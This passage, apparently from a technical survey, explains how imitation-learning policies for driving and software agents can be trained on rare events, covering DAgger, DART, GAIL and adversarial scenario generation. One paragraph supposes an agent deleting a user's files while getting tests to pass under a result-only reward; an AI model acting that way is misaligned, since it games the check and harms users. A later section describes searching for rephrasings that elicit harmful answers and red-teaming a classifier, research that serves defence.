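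The difficulty model's labels came from simulations in which software drove badly, so they contain information that careful drivers' demonstrations lack. But reweighting or selecting segments cannot show what the expert would do in positions that the new agent reaches only through its own mistakes.

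## Does training on the learner's own mistakes close the gap?

A driving policy trained to imitate careful drivers must be able to steer back if the car drifts onto the hard shoulder, but it has few examples to learn from because those drivers seldom drift. One way to get examples is to let the policy drive until it drifts and then ask a human driver what it should do. Scoring the outcome instead lets the policy learn by trial and error without an expert.

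### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned the first idea into an algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation):

1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the turns, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless positions.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
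4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

Each round still uses ordinary behaviour cloning, but the situations now come from the learner. This improves on cloning's bound of $\varepsilon H^2$ for a trip of $H$ steps. For the best policy that DAgger produces, the extra cost over the expert is at most about

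$$uH\varepsilon_N,$$

plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$, as before, is the most that one mistake can cost with the expert taking over. With an error rate of one in 100,000, trips of 1,000 steps and $u = 5$, the bound falls from 10 to 0.05. The real improvement may be smaller, because one policy now has to fit the learner's odd situations as well as the expert's. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is no better than cloning's.

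The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped training loss, which neural networks don't have. With only a few trips per round, it requires a number of rounds proportional to $u^2H^2$, which is about a million even when $u$ is 1.

The results in practice were much better. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track floating in space. Training the clone on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger used one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's player also got stuck, but the expert then supplied the right actions for those situations, and the player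 learned them.

The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where misreading a letter affected only the prediction of the next one. Cloning recognised 83.6% of characters and DAgger 85.5%.

A learner can fall off the track in a video game without harming anyone, but on a real road a half-trained policy has to get into dangerous situations before an expert can label them. A safety driver who takes over early keeps the car safe but also keeps the later, more dangerous situations out of the data. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) gives the risk of running a half-trained policy, along with the tedium of labelling, as a reason for DAgger's limited use in practice.

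### Disturbing the demonstrator instead

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's actions. For example, a motor might nudge the steering wheel now and then while a person drives. The person corrects each nudge, so the recording contains examples of recovery. The training data record the driver's intended actions, so the policy doesn't learn to copy the nudges.

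The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART first trains a policy on a few demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, in direction as well as size. It then draws noise with the same pattern, scaled to the error expected of the final policy. In simulated walking tasks, noise equally strong in every direction worked poorly.

Noise helps because it makes the KL divergence from the learner's trips to the expert's finite. Without noise, that divergence is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the expert never takes. Normally distributed noise gives every action some probability. A smaller divergence then gives a tighter bound on the harm from covariate shift. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' finding that errors compound less when demonstrations spread out around the expert's usual path.

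DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking tasks. On the most complex task, which used a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger had to run policies that earned 80% less reward than the demonstrator. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per policy, the robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with plain cloning. With stronger noise, the success rate fell to 72%, possibly because the noise made the robot harder to control.

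The method assumes that people demonstrate equally well while something disturbs their controls. It also assumes a single best action in each situation, which *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* identifies as a major limitation. Small disturbances also produce only small deviations. A car can learn from them how to return from the edge of its lane, but not how to recover from a spin, because deliberately causing one would be too dangerous.

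### Language-model agents

For a software agent, the expert can be a stronger model and the dangerous situation can occur on a disposable copy of a computer, which greatly reduces DAgger's two main drawbacks. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model start fixing a software bug, then passed control to an expert model at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert continued from the student's history and code, including any errors, without being told that another model had produced them. If the finished repair passed the project's tests, the researchers trained the student on the expert's part of the session.

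They also measured covariate shift directly by converting session histories into vectors and comparing the student's with the expert's. The distance rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept growing after that, even though the student had already trained on the expert's demonstrations.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, training on expert corrections gave a relative improvement over ordinary cloning of 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 39.0% of problems after training on an equal mixture of corrections and full expert sessions, 23 more problems than after training on about the same number of expert sessions alone.

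The results depended heavily on which data was used for training. The larger model solved 40.0% at best, but only 31.8% when it also trained on the student's part of each session, which removed nearly all the benefit. Some sessions that passed the tests contained long loops of the same command, and leaving them in reduced the score to 36.4%. Lauffer and colleagues note that their method lacks DAgger's guarantee because the expert controls the rest of the session after the switch.

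In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) go further and start from sessions that have already failed. They had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt tasks in a computer terminal and saved the machine's state after each failure. A stronger model then tried to repair the damage. It was told that the attempt had failed, but not which hidden test it had failed. They used about 10,000 successful repairs as training data.

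A stage of reinforcement learning followed. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and a checker scored the results. When an attempt failed, the researchers could save its final state and later have the model make 16 attempts to recover from there. They favoured recent failures, because a model's typical mistakes change as it learns. The share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved on the first attempt rose as follows:

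| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 20.2% |
| Teacher's repairs only | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning that includes recovery | 34.8% |

Some of the gain may come from something other than better recovery, because the trained model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on a mathematics contest in which it had no environment to repair. Xie and colleagues found that the model recovered from at most 32% of errors in four of five categories, all except misuse of commands.

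Both studies measured task success, not safety. Xie and colleagues removed repairs that broke an explicit constraint of the task from the teacher's data, but the later reinforcement learning rewarded only the final result. An agent that deleted a user's files while getting the tests to pass would receive full reward unless the tests checked those files. Training to recover also can't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a private document to the wrong person.

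### What a reward adds

An expert's label specifies which action to take, whereas a *reward* scores what happens. A developer can therefore compute a reward in any situation a simulator can produce, even if no person has demonstrated a response. If an engineer puts a mattress on a simulated road, behaviour cloning has no recorded action to compare with the policy's, but a penalty for hitting things still lowers the policy's score when it hits the mattress.

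Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two signals in a driving method called BC-SAC. In simplified form, it looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count less, $D$ is the set of human demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. The first average runs over situations that the policy itself reaches and the second over recorded ones. In a situation far from every recording, only the first gives the policy much guidance.

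The reward also accounts for harm, though crudely. It is zero while the car stays more than a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and falls steadily as the car gets closer. Near misses lower the score, so the policy can learn from them before it crashes. This reward worked better than one that penalised only crashes. It has no terms for traffic lights or courtesy, so the policy has to learn those from the human data.

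The demonstrations came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues ranked scenarios by difficulty, using a model from Bronstein and colleagues that predicts collisions. They then tested policies in simulation on the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of scenarios, as well as on a general sample. The table shows the share of ten-second scenarios in which the car hit something or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10%. MGAIL is an adversarial imitation method that trains in simulation.

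| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest group, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the best imitation method, and 55% less often than plain cloning. On the general sample, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC. BC-SAC also drove shorter distances, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. In a separate test, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making safety much worse.

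In another comparison, BC-SAC's reward made up for some missing demonstrations. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1% of scenarios instead of the full dataset, cloning's failure rate on the general sample rose from 4.35% to 6.85%. BC-SAC's rate stayed at about 3.4%, although its cars again covered less distance.

Other vehicles in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so if the policy slowed where the human driver had not, the car behind might drive into it. Such collisions made up 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that the researchers examined and 6 of the 40 MGAIL failures. Every scenario also came from a recording, and even the hardest 1% of them are common compared with a hazard that arises once in a million trips.

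### Later work with rewards

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction to recorded scenarios. The team, at the self-driving company Waabi, trained simulated motorway traffic partly on recordings and partly on artificial emergencies, such as a car cutting in or braking hard. The policy imitated human drivers only on the recordings, because nobody had demonstrated a response to the artificial scenes, but it was penalised for collisions in both. On types of emergency held out of training, its collision rate was 5.0%, against 11.8% for a policy that learned by imitation in simulation. This is good evidence that a reward can teach responses that carry over to a new kind of event. But safety engineers had designed all the types, and the policies controlled background traffic in a simulator, not a real car.

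In a later Waymo project, Peng, Luo and colleagues also reduced collisions by adding reinforcement learning to models first trained on recordings (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine Tuning for Autonomous Driving*).

Rewards can also help when the demonstrator could see things the learner can't. If a human driver could see past a parked van but the policy can't, cloning still trains the policy to copy the driver. A penalty for collisions gives it a reason to creep forward and look. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested policies that saw less than their demonstrators, and adding a reward term weighted at a twentieth of the cloning term improved their safety scores.

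### Self-play

In *self-play*, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation and learn from rewards, so human demonstrations are optional. The surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Gigaflow, a system from 2025, used self-play on artificial maps. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), its policy reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

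For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Gigaflow's figure looks much better than either, but its cars were driving among copies of themselves. Those copies might settle on a convention that no human driver knows, such as letting the faster car go first. *SPACeR* (2025) treats this drift from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to real-world use and counters it by rewarding agents for driving as a model of human traffic would. The 2026 project also tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, as a step towards driving in the city of Tartu, but did not match them.

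Earlier self-play policies also received the exact positions of everything relevant, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that a car's own sensors can hardly supply these. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, got around this by combining self-play with DAgger. They first trained a small teacher by self-play with exact positions. A larger student then drove every car in the simulation using simple images that showed vehicles and pedestrians as boxes. Wherever the student ended up, the researchers copied the simulation, let the teacher drive on from there and used the teacher's path as the student's training label. Finally, they adapted the student's vision to real camera images.

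This version of DAgger doesn't need a human expert, and nobody is hurt when it crashes. In a test with a smaller network, it needed about 1/3,000 as many steps as reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes. Their policy averaged 38.5 points, against 35.7 for the same network trained to copy human drivers. With a simpler network, the scores were 33.2 and 20.7. They also compared ways of training the simpler network in their own simulator before testing it in HUGSIM. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning car per scene scored 30.1, and self-play DAgger scored 33.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the network on situations its own driving had led to, and relatively little came from having copies of it drive the other cars.

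The self-play policy scored worse than the cloned policy (21.6 against 32.5) in the most extreme scenarios, where other cars try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues found that the cloned policy often escaped by driving fast, while their self-play policy gave way and got stuck. Across the whole test, the self-play policy's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the cloned policy. Slower collisions are preferable, but they don't show that the policy handles rare aggression well.

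Although the policy never copied a human path, its training still depended on human recordings. Each simulation began from one of 335,000 recorded scenes, and pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements. The simulator had no debris, unusual obstacles or weather, so the cars could not encounter a hazard such as a mattress on the road, even over billions of steps.

### Hazards that the learner does not cause

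In the running example, the fleet may meet hazards five times as often as the recorded drivers because it lacks their careful habits, such as slowing beside an ice-cream van. If DAgger taught it all of those habits, the fleet would meet hazards only as often as the drivers did, and the missing mass would fall from 1.8% per trip to 0.37%. The remaining 0.37% would come from hazards that careful drivers meet too, such as a mattress falling off the truck in front.

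The learner's own trips are no better a source of those hazards than anyone else's. In 100,000 trips, each missing kind of hazard has about a 9.5% chance of appearing, so the company would find roughly 350 of the 3,680, about as many as it would find by recording 100,000 more trips by its drivers. The learner's trips are a better source of examples of its own mistakes. If the learner strays over a lane line on 1% of its trips, 100,000 trips contain about 1,000 examples of a situation that careful drivers may never have recorded.

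While the policy still drives less safely than the human drivers, it finds hazards faster. If it encountered them at five times the drivers' rate, 100,000 trips would reveal about 1,450 of the missing kinds. But the company would find them by exposing an unprepared policy to them, with a safety driver as the only protection.

Software agents have the same problem. A saved terminal session contains the damage the agent did, but it won't contain a server failure or a malicious file unless one occurred during the session by chance or someone introduced it. A simulator with a reward could train a policy on any of these events if its designers thought to include them.

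## Do adversarial training objectives reach events the data lack?

Developers can use adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for situations that the current policy handles badly and the policy then trains on them, so they don't have to rely on a simulator's designers to think of every emergency. The word "adversarial" also describes an imitation method in which the policy's opponent is a classifier that compares its behaviour with the demonstrations. That method fixes a different fault of behaviour cloning and doesn't search for emergencies.

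### Imitation with a classifier as the opponent

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained two networks against each other, a method now usually called GAIL. The *discriminator* $D$ takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. The policy tries to make its own pairs look like the demonstrator's. Together they solve

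$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \lambda H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $H$ measures how random the policy's actions are and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. In each round the policy acts in a simulator, the discriminator trains on the new pairs alongside the recorded ones, and the policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step that lowers its average $\log D$.

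The first average runs over situations that the learner's own actions lead to, which behaviour cloning never trains on. If the policy drifts onto the hard shoulder, the discriminator soon learns that such pairs of situation and action come from the learner, and the policy scores worse until it learns to stay off the shoulder or get back from it. No expert has to label these situations. Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best possible discriminator and leaving aside the term for randomness, the policy minimises a divergence between its *occupancy measure* and the expert's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy is in each situation and takes each action there, so the objective matches situations as well as actions.

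In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL used about as much simulated practice as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from a reward.

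For an event that no demonstration contains, the objective gives almost no guidance. Write $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ for the two occupancy measures. The best discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)}.$$

If no recording includes a mattress on the road, the recorded $\rho_E$ is zero for every action the policy could take there. $D^*$ is then 1, and $\log D^*$ is 0, the worst possible score, whether the policy brakes or accelerates. Where learner and demonstrator behave identically, the score is $\log\tfrac12$, or about −0.69. The objective therefore encourages the policy to avoid the situation, but the policy can't control whether a mattress falls off the truck in front. Ho and Ermon rejected exact matching for a related reason, because with a finite sample it would forbid the learner from visiting any state-action pair missing from the sample.

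If the simulator includes mattresses, the policy can still learn from what happens after the event. If a collision ends the simulated trip, the policy loses the good scores it would have earned later, so it learns to avoid the collision. But if the simulator lets the car bump over the mattress and carry on, the policy could learn to ignore it. Driving straight over the mattress is then the quickest way back to situations that look like the recordings, whereas stopping on a motorway looks like nothing in them.

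A policy trained with GAIL can also fail to learn the response to a rare event that the recordings do contain, because the penalty for missing it is small and bounded. If a hazard occurs with probability $p$, and every demonstrator brakes while the policy always accelerates, the hazard adds $2p\log 2$, or about $1.4p$, to the divergence that GAIL minimises. It can't add more than that. Under maximum likelihood, the penalty would grow without limit as the policy's probability of braking in that hazard approached zero.

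This may help explain a finding in *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2018), which compared the total cost of individual trips using the expert's own cost function. On several control tasks, GAIL performed well on average, but a small number of its trips went very badly, giving its costs a heavier tail than the expert's.

Their correction adds the conditional value at risk of a trip's cost, here the average over the worst tenth of trips, to the GAIL objective. On five tasks, it reduced this tail cost, measured relative to the expert's, by 22 to 89 percentage points without worsening average performance. Each estimate came from 50 trips, so the worst tenth was only five trips. Because the true costs are unknown during training, the method calculates them from the discriminator's output. It therefore gives the most weight to the trips that look least like the demonstrator's, which may not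 be the most harmful.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds knowledge from outside the demonstrations. The last layer of its policy turns unsafe actions into safe ones, using a model of how vehicles move and worst-case assumptions about other road users. Geiger and Straehle proved that the imitation error grows linearly with trip length if the layer is present during training. If developers add the layer only afterwards, the error can grow quadratically, because the layer's corrections lead to situations the policy did not encounter in training.

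### Searching for traffic that causes crashes

In adversarial scenario training, the opponent controls part of the environment. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{f\in\mathcal F} \; J(\pi,f),$$

where $f$ describes how the surrounding traffic behaves, $\mathcal F$ is the set of behaviours that count as realistic, and $J$ is the average total reward. The inner minimum finds the worst realistic traffic for the current policy, and the outer maximum improves the policy against it. Unlike worst-group reweighting, which can only choose among recorded groups, this search can produce manoeuvres that nobody recorded. Like other training with a reward, it needs no demonstration of the right response.

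Solving this exactly is impractical. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, approximate it by changing the path of one other vehicle in a recorded scene:

1. Pick one of 500 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and keep its first second.
2. Use a traffic model trained on ordinary driving to predict many possible paths for the other vehicle, each with a probability $P_i$.
3. Look up the paths that the policy itself took on its most recent attempts at this scene, each with a probability $Q_j$.
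4. Score each of the other vehicle's paths by
$$P_i \sum_j Q_j\, C_{ij},$$
where $C_{ij}$ is zero if the two cars never touch. If they do touch, it is $\alpha^k$, where $k$ is the time step of first contact and $\alpha$ is at most 1, so that later and less certain collisions count for less.
5. Replay the scene with the highest-scoring path, let the policy drive, and update it by reinforcement learning with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions.

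Suppose the traffic model gives the other car a probability of 0.90 of keeping its lane, 0.05 of cutting in and 0.001 of swerving across two lanes. If the lane-keeping path would hit none of the policy's recent paths, the cut-in 40% of them and the swerve all of them, their scores with $\alpha = 1$ are 0, 0.02 and 0.001. CAT picks the cut-in. Once the policy has learned to leave room for the cut-in, its score falls and a different path may score highest.

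Earlier methods could take minutes to create one such scene, which is too slow for training runs with millions of attempts. CAT only compares predicted paths with stored ones. It simplifies the problem by allowing only one attacking car, which Zhang and colleagues justify by noting that most accidents involve two road users.

### Attackers that keep learning

CAT's traffic model stays fixed while the policy improves. The policy's remaining weaknesses then move towards manoeuvres that the model hardly ever proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces a method called ADV-0 that trains the attacker as well. ADV-0 also changes the attacker's aim. CAT looks only for collisions, while ADV-0 looks for anything that lowers the policy's total reward, including leaving the road or stalling at a junction. For a scene $X$, the ideal attacker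 would draw the other car's path $Y$ from

$$P^*(Y\mid X) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)\; e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau},$$

where $P_{\text{prior}}$ is the ordinary traffic model and $\tau$ sets how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths.

To approximate this distribution, the researchers generate pairs of paths, estimate which one would reduce the policy's performance more, and train the attacker to prefer it. A penalty keeps the attacker close to the ordinary traffic model. The researchers make these estimates without running the simulator, by comparing each path with the policy's recent driving. The estimates rank two paths correctly about 80% of the time.

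The table shows how often policies crashed in different kinds of traffic, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. The heuristic attacker is a simpler baseline.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | Heuristic attacker | CAT's attacker | ADV-0's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
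| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

ADV-0's policies did best even against attackers they had not trained with, so they had learned more than how to beat one opponent. They also crashed less in ordinary recorded traffic.

A more demanding test used real events mined from held-out recordings, such as moments when two road users were less than 0.4 seconds from colliding. With traffic that reacted to the policy, the rate of near misses was 90% after training on recorded traffic, 83% after CAT, 74% after training against the heuristic attacker and 63% after ADV-0. This is the best evidence that training on invented attacks prepares a policy for real rare events, but these events had been recorded, and they came from the same dataset as the training scenes.

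Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also cut the crash rates of two planners that had first learned from recorded driving, one from 35.7% to 26.3% and the other from 39.6% to 30.5%. Both still did slightly worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning from the start. The paper attributes this partly to covariate shift left over from behaviour cloning and partly to delays in replanning.

The theory offers less assurance than the experiments. A theorem in the paper bounds performance in real traffic from below by performance against the attacker, minus

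$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the attacker's average divergence from the ordinary traffic model, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of a situation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is doubtful for exactly the events of interest.

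Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combined adversarial scenes like CAT's with an expert that can take over. A group of networks predicts the danger of the policy's next moves and the uncertainty of that prediction. The expert drives when the combined signal crosses a threshold, which drops in unfamiliar situations, and the policy trains on the expert's actions. In 100 held-out adversarial scenes, the policy collided 13.2% of the time, against 43.8% for a standard reinforcement learner and 29.0% for an earlier method that also penalises predicted danger. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the danger signal and the expert's corrections rather than the adversarial scenes. The expert was another trained policy, so its own experience limits the quality of its corrections.

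### Scenes that nobody could survive

An attacker that maximises crashes may create a scene in which every response ends in a crash. The policy cannot learn from such a scene which action is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that these scenes can also make the policy overly conservative in general, and try to remove them from training.

The researchers tested each candidate attack on a rule-based driver that was given the exact future path of every other vehicle. A scene counted as solvable if this driver avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of the route. They then trained the attacker to favor solvable scenes. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606, about 4% of the total, to 20. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, and the cars still came within an average of 0.58 seconds of a collision.

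They then trained a network to predict whether the current policy would succeed in a given scene, and chose scenes with low predicted success more often. The table gives results on 98 test scenes.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
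| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted success | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

Filtering out the unsolvable scenes lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by 1.2 percentage points, or about one scene in 98. That is less than the variation between training runs, so the benefit of the filter alone is uncertain. The full method has a clearer advantage over CAT, and it got the crash rate below 16% with about 40% fewer training steps. A policy that crashes in 12% of nine-second scenes is still far from safe enough for the road. These experiments compare ways of training small research policies, and it is unclear how much a far better policy would gain.

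The filter also rejects some solvable scenes. Its rule-based test driver brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind, but it steers only to follow the planned lane. If the only way to survive is to swerve, this driver crashes and the filter counts the scene as unsolvable. The attacker then learns to avoid scenes that would have taught the policy to swerve. A more skilled test driver would reduce the problem, and Mei and colleagues suggest using several.

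### Caution and lost frequencies

A policy trained among adversarial cars may react to ordinary cars as if they were adversarial too. Suppose a hard stop carries a penalty of 1, for the delay and the risk of being hit from behind, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. The policy should then brake hard for a car in the next lane when the chance of a cut-in exceeds 1%. In real traffic the chance might be 0.1%, so the policy should keep going. But if half the cars in training cut in, the best policy in training brakes for all of them until it can tell which ones are harmless.

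The usual remedy is to mix adversarial scenes with ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues start with recorded scenes only and raise the chance of creating a new attack to 90% by halfway through training. They keep the recorded scenes in the library throughout, along with up to five attacks based on each. ADV-0 limits the problem through $\tau$, which controls how randomly the attacker chooses paths. When $\tau$ was close to zero, the attacker always chose the most harmful path and the policy learned less well. A value of 0.1 worked best, and at 5 the attacks were too random to expose many weaknesses.

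So far, adversarial training has made policies only slightly more cautious in tests. In both tables above, the adversarially trained policies crashed less in recorded traffic too, and those of Mei and colleagues completed more of the route. Hu and colleagues' policy drove about 5% slower than the standard reinforcement learner in both kinds of traffic. The planners fine-tuned with ADV-0 also lost some efficiency. But these tests used short scenes, many chosen for their complex interactions, and would probably not show whether a policy brakes needlessly once an hour on an empty road.

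Mixing doesn't restore the true frequencies either. Bringing cut-ins below 1% in the example would require drawing fewer than one car in 50 from the adversarial part of the mixture, and the policy would then train on few attacks. Importance weights could correct the balance exactly, but the results from Bronstein and colleagues suggest that they would undo much of the extra emphasis on danger.

Without the real frequencies, developers also can't tell from a 31% crash rate in adversarial traffic how many crashes to expect per million miles. Feng and colleagues could convert their staged crashes into a real rate because their method recorded how much more likely it had made each dangerous move. CAT always picks the highest-scoring path and gives every other path a probability of zero, so reweighting its scenes cannot recover the real rate.

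Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, object to choosing training scenes by risk, because the riskiest scenes do not necessarily teach the most. They train copies of a policy on different mixtures of scenes, keep the copies that perform best, and pass on both their mixtures and what they have learned to the next copies. This reduced the shortfall in performance by up to 25% compared with their baseline. The method takes a lot of computation, but a simpler schedule based on the patterns they found still achieved a 19% reduction. The method also depends on the scenes used to compare the copies. If none of those scenes contains a mattress, a mixture that teaches the policy about mattresses is no more likely to be kept for doing so.

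### Events outside the search

The realism requirement keeps the attacker from generating cars that jump sideways, but it also makes the attacker depend on the recordings. In ADV-0's formula, the probability of an attack is the probability the ordinary traffic model gives it, multiplied by a factor for harm. If the traffic model gives an event zero probability, the attacker does too, however harmful the event would be.

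Very small probabilities cause a similar problem in practice. Mei and colleagues draw 32 candidate paths for each scene. If the traffic model gives a manoeuvre a one-in-a-million chance, there is only a 0.003% chance that it will be among them, and an attacker can't select a path that it never draws. Training the attacker, as ADV-0 does, makes harmful manoeuvres more common among the candidates, but only manoeuvres that the attacker has already drawn or similar ones.

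The larger restriction is that the attacker in CAT and the methods built on it controls only the path of another road user through a recorded scene. Changing that path cannot produce a mattress in the road, a flooded underpass or a construction worker turning a stop sign around. Success against unfamiliar attackers doesn't show that a policy can handle such events, because the attackers in those tests were also vehicles.

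Suppose 1,000 of the 3,680 kinds of hazard missing from the company's recordings are unusual manoeuvres by other vehicles. If adversarial training taught the policy to handle all of them, 2,680 kinds would remain, and the missing mass would fall from 0.37% to 0.27% per trip. The company could also let the attacker place objects on the road or change the weather, and photorealistic scene-editing tools make this easier. But someone would still have to decide which objects and what weather the attacker may use.

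### Language models

For a language model, the search can run over different wordings of a request, because Angell and colleagues found that even a harmless-looking rephrasing can make a harmful answer far more likely. A developer who finds such a wording can add it to the training data with a refusal as the correct answer. The correct response is harder to specify in driving, where it depends on the details of the scene.

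*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt to make a language system almost never fail in one specific way. The researchers wanted it to continue stories without describing an injury. A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier rejected those it flagged as describing an injury. Contractors then looked for injuries the classifier missed, with and without a software tool, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these examples.

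After this training, the contractors took about twice as long to find another failure, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. Performance on ordinary stories didn't change. If search time is inversely proportional to how common the findable failures are, training had removed about half of them. Making them a thousand times rarer would take ten halvings, and each would require more searching than the last.

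The classifiers also raised false alarms. All four versions rejected two harmless continuations, one in which a character who had already cut himself said that it didn't hurt, and another about a cracked mirror. The system could tolerate these errors because the language model can write a different continuation, and the researchers found that a very strict classifier didn't reduce quality much. False alarms are a bigger problem in a car, because it can't undo unnecessary braking.

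Developers can also search over a model's internal activations, an approach called *latent adversarial training*. For a prompt $x$ with a correct answer $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,\delta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\delta$ is a change to its activations while it reads the prompt. The inner maximum finds the small change that makes the correct answer least probable, and training makes the model give that answer anyway. Nobody has to find a wording that triggers the failure, which is useful when the triggering wording is rare or hard to guess.

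The limit $\varepsilon$ serves the same purpose as the realism requirement in driving. If it is too small, the search stays close to behaviour the model already gets right, but if it is too large, the model trains against internal states that no text would produce and may refuse ordinary requests. Developers can counter this by including ordinary prompts with their normal answers in the same training run. The search also depends on someone specifying the correct answer. In the story project, the contractors were looking for injuries, so they would not have marked a continuation that was harmful in some other way.

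## Do counterfactual and simulated demonstrations supply what is missing?

Behaviour cloning needs situations paired with good actions, but the situations don't have to have happened. Engineers can make a *counterfactual demonstration* by changing one thing in a recording, such as the car's position in its lane or whether a pedestrian steps out, and pairing the changed scene with the action that would then be right. The policy trains on these demonstrations with the usual log loss, and they can give weight to situations that never appear in the recordings.

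The recorded driver's action fitted the original scene, so the action for the altered scene has to come from another source, such as a simple rule, an optimiser, a stronger model or a person. The policy will learn whatever action that source provides, even if it is wrong.

### Shifted images of the road

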